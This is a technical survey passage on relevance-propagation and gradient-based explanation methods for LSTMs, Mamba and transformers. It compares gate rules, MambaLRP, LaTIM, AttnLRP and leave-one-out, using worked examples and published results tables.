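Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured what vanishing gradients do to explanations. Their starting point is a derivation for the LSTM. They drop the terms that contain weight matrices, which die out if the largest eigenvalue of the matrices is below 1, and are left with one factor per step:

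$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t.$$

This overstates the decay. The cell applies the output gate and the tanh when it computes its output from the memory, not when it carries the memory to the next step. With $f_t = 1$, $o_t = 0.5$ and $c_t = 1$, the formula multiplies the gradient by 0.21 at every step, which leaves less than a millionth of it after ten steps. On the direct path through the memory, that factor applies only once. Their conclusion that the forget gate controls how long saliency lasts still holds.

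The experiments used sequences of 100 steps with 100 features each, filled with random noise. Within a box covering certain steps and features, 1 was added for one class and subtracted for the other. The overlap between the input and the gradient saliency of several networks was then measured, where 0 means no overlap.

| Position of the box | Plain LSTM: accuracy | Plain LSTM: overlap | With input-cell attention: accuracy | With input-cell attention: overlap |
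|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Middle | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Late | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The first row is weak evidence about explanations, because the plain LSTM had not learned the task and a correct heatmap would have had nothing to show in the early steps. The second row is more important, because the LSTM classified almost every sequence correctly using the middle steps, but its saliency map missed them completely. The LSTM may have stored its decision in a saturated state, as the small tanh network did.

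Input-cell attention, their remedy, changes the network. At each step the LSTM cell receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far instead of the current input alone:

$$M_t = A_t X_t, \qquad A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big),$$

where the rows of $X_t$ are the inputs up to step $t$, and each row of $A_t$ holds weights that add up to 1. The last cell thus has a direct connection to the first input, and the gradient no longer has to pass through every step in between. When Ismail and colleagues gave only the last ten steps this connection, saliency reached further back than in the plain LSTM but still disappeared.

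They also used brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Networks trained on the rest period alone identified the task no better than chance, so that period held no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the features that the plain LSTM's saliency ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the top tenth ranked by the network with input-cell attention lowered the same plain LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The LSTM was therefore using features that its own gradient had ranked too low.

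The gradient correctly reflected that an input at the end of the sequence can still change the state, while an early one no longer can. The study provides only limited evidence about LRP, because Ismail and colleagues used plain saliency to represent the more complex gradient-based methods. They justified this with a proof that LRP-ε is a gradient with modified derivatives, but the modification removes the effect of saturation. Input-cell attention makes a different network easier to explain, but it does not help explain an LSTM already in use.

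Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi proposed another remedy in 2021, saliency guided training, which leaves the architecture unchanged. During training it masks the features with the smallest gradients and penalises differences between the network's outputs for the masked and original inputs. This too produces a new network, so it does not explain one that has already been trained.

### Dividing relevance between a gate and a signal

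The second problem is that gradient times input doubles the relevance at each product. If a neuron computes $p = g \cdot s$, where $g$ is a gate and $s$ a signal, the derivative with respect to $g$ is $s$ and the derivative with respect to $s$ is $g$, so each factor receives the full value $gs$. Ten such products in a row could multiply the relevance by 1,024.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A gate near zero makes the product small, so the product contributes little to the neurons above and receives little relevance to pass on. In the memory example, the new entry of 2.2 is the sum of 1.8 from the old memory and 0.4 from the new signal, so the old memory gets 82%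 of the relevance and the new signal 18%, and both shares already reflect the gates.

In the same year Ding and colleagues, who studied machine translation, divided the relevance in proportion to the values of the two factors. Later papers added two more rules, one that uses the absolute values and one that splits the relevance equally. The table shows how each rule divides the relevance for a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.8, whose product has a relevance of −0.72.

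| Rule | Gate | Signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.72 | −0.72 | −1.44 |
| All to the signal | 0 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Proportional | −6.48 | 5.76 | −0.72 |
| Proportional to absolute values | −0.38 | −0.34 | −0.72 |
| Equal split | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.72 |

The proportional rule treats the gate and the signal as if the neuron had added them instead of multiplying them. A gate is always positive, so when the signal is negative and of similar size, the sum in the denominator is close to zero and the scores become very large, as with LRP-0.

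In their 2019 chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues justify the signal-only rule with deep Taylor decomposition. Write $z_g$ and $z_s$ for the weighted sums that feed the gate and the signal. The relevance model for the product is

$$\hat R_p(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\, \tanh(z_s)\, c_p,$$

with $c_p$ held constant. The sigmoid never reaches zero, so the model is zero only where $z_s = 0$, and the nearest root point is $(z_g, 0)$. The expansion's term for the gate contains the factor $\tanh(0)$ and vanishes, so the gate gets nothing. This is true for every root point, which makes the result firmer than most rules derived this way.

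The term for the signal is $\sigma(z_g)\, z_s\, c_p$, which is too large because tanh grows more slowly than a straight line. At $z_s = 2$ the term is about twice the relevance available to distribute. The expansion is exact only if the signal is linear or passes through a ReLU instead of a tanh. For ordinary LSTMs, the rule assigns all the relevance to the signal.

The derivation also gives a gate no relevance on the technicality that a sigmoid can approach zero but never reach it. In practice a gate at 0.001 is closed, and an explanation that never considers a closed gate leaves out one way the output could have been different.

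### Word deletion and arithmetic

The first test of the signal-only rule used film reviews. A pair of LSTMs, one reading each sentence forwards and the other backwards, sorted sentences into five classes from very negative to very positive. The network reached 46.3% accuracy on the five classes and 82.9% when it only had to tell positive from negative. Arras and colleagues compared LRP with the squared gradient on 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words. They deleted up to five words per sentence, either the most relevant words of correctly classified sentences or the least relevant words of misclassified ones. In both cases, deleting the words chosen by LRP changed the accuracy most. Deleting the words with the smallest squared gradients corrected fewer mistakes than deleting random words. Squared gradients can't be negative, so the smallest ones belong to words that hardly matter, such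 as "of" and "that".

With "very negative" as the class to explain, the "n't" in a sentence about not wasting money got negative relevance, while the "n't" in "isn't worth" got positive relevance. The network had evidently learned that a negation reverses what follows it. Most of the relevance fell in the second half of the sentences, which Arras and colleagues suggest is because reviewers tend to save their judgement for the end. With "neutral" as the class, though, the relevance concentrated on the last steps of each LSTM (the start of the sentence for the backward one), as it would if the LSTMs were forgetting earlier steps.

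Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, then compared the gate rules, first on arithmetic, where the right answer is known, and then on the same film reviews. In the arithmetic tasks, an LSTM with a single memory cell reads a sequence of numbers, two of which are in a separate input slot. It has to output the sum of those two or, in the second task, the first minus the second. They trained 50 such networks per task on sequences of 4 to 10 numbers and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14, which the networks solved almost perfectly. A correct explanation assigns relevance only to the two numbers in the separate slot, in proportion to their values.

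The table's second column shows how much accuracy falls when up to three of the most relevant words are deleted, on a scale where random deletion is 0 and the strongest method is 100. The strongest method measures how removing each word changes the predicted probability. Occlusion in the table instead measures the change in the score. Contextual decomposition is a method for LSTMs that splits every state into a part due to the chosen word and a remainder.

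| Method | Word deletion | Addition: share of relevance on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation with first and second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 99.95% | 0.99, −0.99 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 54% | 0.08, −0.29 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 18% | 0.03, −0.08 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 99.7% | 0.98, −0.99 |
| Occlusion | 96 | 99.8% | 0.99, −0.69 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 99.9% | −0.26, −0.50 |

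Subtraction is harder than addition because the network must remember which number came first. Occlusion fails on subtraction, probably because the network has never seen a sequence with only one chosen number. Gradient times input passes both arithmetic tests because the networks compute a nearly linear function, with little saturation to distort the gradient. It falls well behind on real sentences.

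The comparison rules out the proportional rule and the equal split for standard LSTMs, but its support for the signal-only rule is narrower. In the chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues report that the rule's arithmetic results get worse when the network has more memory cells, which suggests that larger networks also store numbers in their gates. They also note that Poerner and colleagues, in a separate test on subject–verb agreement, found that the best methods were LRP and DeepLIFT, both with the signal-only rule. That rule remains the usual choice. For example, *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026), which covers LSTMs inside networks for changing graphs, gives the signal connections a weight of 1 and the gate connections a weight of 0.

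### When the gate decides

The main objection to the signal-only rule is that it gives a gate no relevance even when the gate decides the output. Arras and colleagues built such a case in the same chapter. An agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, but a coin counts only if the agent has already picked up a moneybag. The reward comes at the end. An LSTM learns to predict the reward from the sequence of states and actions, and LRP then divides the prediction among the steps to show which ones led to the reward.

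When all relevance went to the signal, the coins received relevance and the moneybag received none. The network had stored that the agent had the bag and used this to open the input gate of a coin counter, so the bag influenced the output only through a gate. With the proportional rule or the equal split, the moneybag and the moves that led to it received relevance, although a little remained in the cell.

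In its simplest form, the prediction is $y = m \cdot k$, where $m$ is 1 if the agent has the bag and $k$ is the number of coins collected afterwards. With $m = 1$ and $k = 3$, the signal-only rule gives the bag 0 and the coins 3, even though the reward would be 0 without the bag. The equal split gives 1.5 to each. The signal-only result is useless for a reinforcement learning system that has to find out which actions lead to reward.

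The equal split thus works in the moneybag network but fails in the standard LSTM, probably because only the standard LSTM has a forget gate. Its memory passes through a product at every step, $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, and an equal split sends half of the product's relevance to the forget gate each time. After ten steps, 1/1,024 of the relevance is left on the memory path, and the rest has gone to the later words that set the gates. The rule therefore makes relevance vanish even if the network forgets nothing.

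Arras and colleagues had removed it on purpose, as part of a redesign that makes LSTMs easier to explain. In the fullest version, the forget gate is always 1, the new signal is always positive so that contributions to the memory cannot cancel, and the remaining gates receive input only from other memory cells, so the network's input reaches the memory only as a signal. The simplest variant has no gates. These networks can in principle solve many of the same problems as standard LSTMs, though they may need more memory cells, and the chapter has no test of how much accuracy they lose on language.

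### Mamba

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is a newer recurrent design for long sequences. It belongs to the state-space models, which update their state by a linear formula. What is new in Mamba is that the coefficients depend on the input:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

$\bar A_t$ acts as the forget gate and $\bar B_t$ as the input gate. The step size $\tau_t$ controls both, through $\bar A_t = \exp(\tau_t A)$ and $\bar B_t = \tau_t B_t$. If $A = -1$, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the state and lets in very little of the input, while a step size of 2 keeps 14% and lets in a lot. The network can therefore skip unimportant words by giving them a small step size. Each block then multiplies the result by another gate, computed from the same input with the SiLU function, $x\,\sigma(x)$.

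In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started from gradient times input, found three places where it breaks conservation, and changed the backward pass at each.

- **The SiLU function.** The derivative of $x\,\sigma(x)$ has an extra term because $\sigma(x)$ also changes with $x$. At $x = 2$ the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18. MambaLRP holds $\sigma(x)$ constant, so the function becomes a multiplication by a fixed number and the relevance is 1.76.
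- **The recurrence.** The coefficients depend on the input, which creates extra terms of the same kind. If $\bar B_t$ were equal to $x_t$, for example, the input term would be $x_t^2$ and gradient times input would return twice that. MambaLRP holds $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ constant, which turns the recurrence into an ordinary linear one for the input at hand.
- **The gated product.** Both factors depend on the input, so relevance doubles in every block.

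For the product, MambaLRP holds half of the output constant:

$$y = \tfrac12\, z_A z_B + \tfrac12\, [z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}.$$

The half rule leaves the value of $y = z_A z_B$ unchanged but halves its derivative. With $z_A = 3x$, $z_B = 2x$ and $x = 1$, the output is 6. Gradient times input gives 12 without the rule and 6 with it, 3 through each factor. This is the same equal split as before, but it needs only a small change to the forward pass. On a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, the explanation took 0.43 seconds, compared with 22.8 seconds for integrated gradients.

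Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried the signal-only rule for this product, holding the gate $z_B$ constant. It did worse than the half rule, with a faithfulness score of 1.58 against 1.98 on film reviews and 3.59 against 4.72 on ImageNet photographs. This is compatible with the LSTM result because the signal-only rule is still used in the recurrence, where the coefficients are held constant and an equal split would halve the relevance at each step. The half rule is used for a product that occurs once per block, however long the sequence is. The SiLU gate is also easier to explain than a sigmoid gate because its output is zero when its input is zero. A sigmoid gate is half open at that point, and the relevance it receives would have to be divided by a sum near zero.

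### How well MambaLRP works

Like Gibaru and Nyiri's test on VGG-16, the faithfulness score measures a gap between two perturbation curves, so a higher score is better. The models were Mamba language models fine-tuned to classify text and Vim-S, a version of Mamba for images.

| Method | Film reviews, Mamba-2.8B | Medical biographies, Mamba-2.8B | ImageNet, Vim-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.04 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
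| SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −1.91 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| MambaAttr (treats the recurrence as attention) | 0.34 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| LRP-0 with a rule for normalisation layers only | 0.82 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

When the rules are left out one at a time, the score on ImageNet falls from 4.72 to 0.14 without the rule for the recurrence, to 4.02 without the half rule, and to 4.62 without the SiLU rule. So the input-dependent coefficients in the recurrence cause most of the damage to gradient-based explanations, and the SiLU function causes very little.

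Smoothing the backward pass, which was essential in VGG-16, hardly helps in Mamba models. In the language models the gamma rule brought no visible improvement, so MambaLRP uses LRP-0 in their linear layers. In Vim-S, a gamma rule adapted to inputs of both signs and applied only in the convolutions raised the score from 4.68 to 4.72. Using the rule in all the linear layers as well lowered the score to 4.20.

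The method can test the old claim that recurrent networks use only recent input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave the 130-million-parameter model 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and explained each of ten words it added. Most of the relevance lay on the last few tokens, but some reached back across the whole text. To complete a sentence with the year 1972, for instance, the model drew on dates much earlier in the text. In another test, a model had to find a passkey hidden in filler text. In one case it gave the correct key, 6300, but the relevance lay on a planted sentence about room 6300, so an accuracy score would have missed that the model was right for the wrong reason.

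Pitorro and Treviso (2025) got a much less favourable result for MambaLRP in *LaTIM*. They trained Mamba models to copy a sequence, so that the correct source of every output token is known, and measured how well each method ranks that source above the other tokens. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. MambaLRP scored 0.40, an attention-like method 0.84 and the variants of LaTIM between 0.85 and 0.88. Part of the gap may come from the benchmark, which counts relevance on the token just written as an error, although a model needs that token to determine which one to copy next. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that MambaLRP usually ranks the immediately preceding token highest. That could explain a modest score, but hardly one below chance, so MambaLRP seems a poor tool for showing which token a model copied.

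LaTIM works forwards. It writes the output at each position as a sum of one term per earlier token, by multiplying out the recurrence:

$$M_{i,j} = C_i\, \bar A_i \bar A_{i-1} \cdots \bar A_{j+1}\, \bar B_j.$$

This is the weight of position $j$'s contribution to position $i$, and the chain of $\bar A$ factors corresponds to the LSTM's product of forget gates. LaTIM also treats the coefficients and the gate as constants, so it shares MambaLRP's central assumption about the recurrence. It needs one approximation, because the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso show that retraining Mamba without the SiLU makes the decomposition exact, and that the retrained model performs about as well. LaTIM also covers Mamba-2, for which nobody had defined MambaLRP at the time.

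Research on these models is still thin. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) counts only a limited number of thorough studies of explanation methods for Mamba. The most direct challenge to holding the coefficients constant is *MambaLIFT*, which explains VMamba, an image classifier that scans the picture in four directions. Like DeepLIFT, it compares the input with a reference, and it gives the coefficients a share of their own. For a product $ab$ with the reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$ and the differences $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, the shares are

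$$R_a = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac12 \Delta a\, \Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac12 \Delta a\, \Delta b.$$

Both of the main gate rules are special cases of this formula. With the earlier gate of 0.9 and signal of −0.8, if both are zero in the reference, each gets −0.36, which is the equal split. If the signal is zero in the reference but the gate is 0.9, the gate gets 0 and the signal −0.72, which is the signal-only rule. If the signal is zero in the reference and the gate is half open, at 0.5, the gate gets −0.16 and the signal −0.56. The credit a gate deserves therefore depends on its reference value, and each fixed rule assumes one. MambaLIFT treats the three-factor term $\tau_t B_t u_t$, in which the step size and the coefficient $B_t$ multiply the input feature $u_t$, in the same way. Each factor receives half of every interaction between it and one other factor, and a third of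 the interaction among all three.

In the pixel-flipping tests, MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP on both sizes of VMamba when the mean colour replaced the removed pixels, but the two were practically level with blurred replacements. This is weak evidence that coefficients should receive a share of the relevance, and the comparison can't isolate that question because MambaLIFT also averages over four random reference images. MambaLIFT's scores add up to the difference in the logit to within rounding error, but the effects of intervening on parts of the mechanism did not add up in the same way.

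## Transformers: rules for attention and normalisation

Most current language models are transformers, which process all their tokens at once and pass information between them through attention. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, as the gates of an LSTM do, so gradient times input counts some of the output twice. Layer normalisation instead makes nearly all the relevance disappear. Two sets of LRP rules address these problems, handling normalisation in the same way but attention differently.

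### How the two layers work

A transformer represents each token as a vector. An attention head multiplies every vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares each token's query with every token's key and uses the results to average the values:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}_i(z) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

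The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns the comparison scores $z$ into positive weights that add up to 1.

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, keeps the numbers in a vector on a common scale:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A learned scale and shift follow. Some language models, including LLaMa, use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

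### Why gradient times input stops adding up

Suppose an attention head has two tokens with the values 3 and 1. The same numbers serve as keys, and the query is 1, so the scores are also 3 and 1. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is $0.88 \times 3 + 0.12 \times 1 = 2.76$. Gradient times input gives 3.27 to the first token, −0.09 to the second and 0.42 to the query, for a total of 3.60, which is almost a third more than the output.

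For any function, the gradient-times-input scores add up to the rate at which the output changes when all inputs grow by the same factor:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{d}{dt} f(t x)\Big|_{t=1}.$$

This equals $f(x)$ if the output grows in proportion to the inputs, as it does in a ReLU network without biases. In the attention head, larger inputs raise the values and also shift the attention weights towards the larger value, so the output grows faster than the inputs.

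Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out the size of the error. The total relevance of the inputs exceeds that of the outputs by

$$2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j},$$

where $y_j$ is the head's output for token $j$, $q_{:j}$ are the comparison scores for that token, and the covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. In the example, the covariance is 0.42, and $2.76 + 2 \times 0.42 = 3.60$. Conservation therefore fails whenever the scores and the values vary together, which is likely because both come from the same tokens.

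LayerNorm fails in the other direction. Doubling all its inputs leaves the output unchanged, so the scores add up to almost nothing. Take the vector (5, 2, −1), whose first entry becomes 1.22 after normalisation. Gradient times input gives the three entries 0.34, −0.27 and −0.07, which sum to zero. In general, the fraction of relevance that survives is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}(x)}{\epsilon + \mathrm{var}(x)},$$

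about a millionth for a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. The single scores need not vanish, so they can still rank the inputs, but their total says nothing about the output. In a small transformer that classified handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that the totals were almost anticorrelated with the network's actual scores.

### Holding the weights and the scale constant

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as fixed numbers in the backward pass. Both layers are then linear, and the plain LRP formula applies. For attention, with $p_{ij}$ the weight of token $i$ in output $j$,

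$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j).$$

For LayerNorm, only the subtraction of the mean remains:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i \left(\delta_{ij} - \tfrac1N\right)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} \left(\delta_{i'j} - \tfrac1N\right)}\, R(y_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of entries and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. In the attention example, the tokens receive 2.64 and 0.12, which add up to the output of 2.76. In the LayerNorm example, the three entries receive 1.36, −0.27 and 0.14, which add up to 1.22.

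A programmer only has to mark the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants and compute gradient times input. Because the backward pass skips part of the network, it is slightly faster than an ordinary one. On film reviews, an explanation took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for plain gradient times input and 0.024 for the prediction.

The attention rule is the same as the signal-only rule for LSTMs and has the same weakness. It gives the query no relevance, even though the query affects the output. With a query of 0, the two weights would be equal and the output would be 2 instead of 2.76.

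To test the rules, Ali and colleagues started from an empty text, added the words back in order of relevance and recorded the average probability of the correct class. The table shows the results for film reviews (IMDB and SST-2), tweets classified as hateful or not, and molecules classified by whether they bind to a certain enzyme. The molecule task used a graph transformer.

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Hateful tweets | Molecules |
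|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 | 0.624 |
| Attention weights combined with their gradients | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.675 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 |
| Attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| Both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 |

Most of the gain comes from the LayerNorm rule. The attention rule alone helps on two of these tasks and does slightly worse than gradient times input on the others. Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small language model, trained here to judge film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But Western male names such as "barry" pushed the prediction furthest towards positive, and "saddam hussein" and "chan" were among the names that pushed it furthest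 towards negative.

The rules don't change the feed-forward layers, which use the ordinary gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early LRP code for transformers therefore omitted the rule for activation functions. Transformers often use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and gradient times input breaks conservation at GELU as it does at Mamba's SiLU.

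### AttnLRP: relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) designed *AttnLRP* so that queries and keys would also receive relevance. Earlier methods for sending relevance through the softmax either passed it through unchanged, as for a ReLU, or divided the remainder from the linear approximation evenly among the scores. Both can give relevance to a score of zero, and the next step then divides by that zero. On the language model LLaMa 2-7b, these methods produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, whereas AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

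AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a linear approximation at the actual input and lets the constant term of that approximation absorb relevance, as a bias does. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax over $N$ scores outputs $1/N$ even if all scores are zero. If the attention weights $s$ have relevance $R_{s}$, the scores receive

$$R_{z_i} = z_i \Big( R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j} \Big).$$

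For the product $O = AV$, the rule first divides relevance among the terms of the sum and then splits each term evenly between the weight and the value:

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip}\, \frac{R_{O_{jp}}}{2\,O_{jp} + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{V_{ip}} = \sum_j A_{ji} V_{ip}\, \frac{R_{O_{jp}}}{2\,O_{jp} + \epsilon}.$$

The even split is the half rule that MambaLRP uses. AttnLRP applies this rule again to the product of queries and keys, and treats normalisation as Ali and colleagues do.

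In the example, the output's relevance of 2.76 splits equally between the values and the attention weights, 1.38 each. The softmax rule passes only 0.21 of the attention weights' share on to the scores, and its constant term absorbs the other 1.17.

| Method | First token | Second token | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.27 | −0.09 | 0.42 | 3.60 |
| Ali and colleagues | 2.64 | 0.12 | 0 | 2.76 |
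| AttnLRP | 1.48 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.59 |

AttnLRP assigns some relevance to the query, but its scores sum to much less than the output, so conservation can't be the reason to prefer it to the simpler rule.

The softmax rule gives the same result as gradient times input for that layer. The whole method is therefore also a modified gradient, which halves the derivative at every product and treats the normalising factor and the slope of each activation function as constants. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a forecasting paper, computes relevance this way in one backward pass.

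A single backward pass needs the activations of every layer in memory. Storing only some of them and recomputing the rest requires a second forward pass, but memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers. Methods that remove one token at a time need a forward pass per token but little memory. For a 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 and a text of 4,096 tokens, the backward pass exceeded the memory of Achtibat and colleagues' machine with four graphics processors, while a removal method still ran.

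### The published comparisons

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods by the gap between two perturbation curves, as in the Mamba tests. They ran this comparison on the image transformer ViT-B-16 with 3,200 ImageNet photographs, and on LLaMa 2-7b with 4,000 texts each from IMDB and Wikipedia. In a separate test, two language models answered questions about a passage, and the researchers scored each method by how often the token it rated most relevant lay inside the marked answer.

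| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, answers | Flan-T5-XL, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention weights combined with their gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Rules of Ali and colleagues | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
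| The same with the gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

For images, almost all the gain comes from the gamma rule in the convolutional and feed-forward layers. Once both methods use it, AttnLRP leads by only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping the softmax in image models if speed matters. They saw no visible gradient noise in language models, so LRP-ε was enough. This agrees with what Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later found for Mamba.

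Achtibat and colleagues separated the causes of the large gains on language models by swapping in their rules one layer type at a time. On IMDB, the attention rules raised the score from 1.72 to 2.09, and the rule for the gates in LLaMa's feed-forward layers raised it to 2.50. On Mixtral, which sends each token to a few of several sub-networks, the attention rules raised the accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70, the gate rule to 0.78 and a rule for the routing to 0.96. More than half of AttnLRP's advantage in these two tests thus comes from the half rule outside attention. Ali and colleagues had not covered gates or routing, so Achtibat and colleagues extended the older method for the comparison by holding these constant as well. Flan-T5 has neither, and the two methods nearly tie on it.

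The question-answering score assumes that the model relied on the marked answer, which Achtibat and colleagues admit is not entirely accurate. The methods still differ clearly in one of their examples, where Mixtral was asked which country Normandy is in and answered "France". AttnLRP gave the most relevance to the word "France" in the passage, while the older rules favoured "Normandy".

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the network. When the language model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", AttnLRP identified a neuron that responds to texts about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified one linked to sweets, and the model placed ice bears in a candy store. The amplified neuron probably caused much of this change, so the experiment is better evidence that the second neuron represents sweets than that "Arctic" depended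 on the first. Relevance patching uses the relevance of neurons inside the network to find the circuits of language models, and in 2026 researchers also used relevance to reduce hallucination in multimodal models, which take in images as well as text.

### Where LRP and leave-one-out disagree

Leave-one-out, called occlusion in the LSTM tests, scores a feature by how far the output falls without it:

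$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Leave-one-out needs one forward pass per feature, so a method that gave the same scores in one backward pass would be valuable. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether LRP gives the same scores, and attributes the differences to two of AttnLRP's rules.

They object to the even split because the relevance it gives each input depends on the order of multiplication. For $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

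You et al. tested the effect in a small network that classified handwritten digits using attention without softmax. Without softmax, the order of multiplication doesn't affect the output, so they could compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ with the same weights. AttnLRP's heatmaps for the two versions should have been identical, but their correlation was 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave the same heatmap for both versions, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37.

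The correlations with leave-one-out are hard to interpret because You et al. first divided each heatmap by its sum, which reverses the sign of the correlation when the sum is negative. The difference between the two versions is a more reliable result, but it affects standard transformers less directly because the softmax between the two products fixes their order.

They also blame the rule for the softmax. They compared AttnLRP with the rules of Ali and colleagues, which skip the softmax, on a twelve-layer BERT model trained to judge film reviews. The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out and the gap between the two perturbation curves.

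| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Rules of Ali and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, which consists of short sentences, skipping the softmax more than doubled the correlation. When You et al. skipped it in only the last six layers, the correlation was 0.55, slightly higher than when they skipped it in all twelve. Skipping it in only the first six gave 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers. The results on the longer IMDB reviews don't support this. Skipping the softmax in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and skipping it in the first seven to nine gave the best results, about 0.30.

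You et al. suggest two reasons for the softmax error. The first is that a softmax gives every token some weight even when all scores are near zero, so LRP spreads relevance over tokens that don't matter. This doesn't fit AttnLRP's formula, which multiplies by the score and so gives a score of zero no relevance. The second is that a linear approximation at the actual input can't predict the large change caused by removing a token. This is more convincing, and it is the same saturation problem as in the LSTM.

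Another flaw of the softmax rule is that adding a constant to every score changes the explanation, even though it can't change the softmax output. In a head with two equal scores and values of 2 and 0, the output is 1 and the attention weights together receive a relevance of 0.5. If both scores are 0, the rule assigns them no relevance. If both are 10, the attention weights are the same, but the rule assigns the scores relevances of 2.5 and −2.5.

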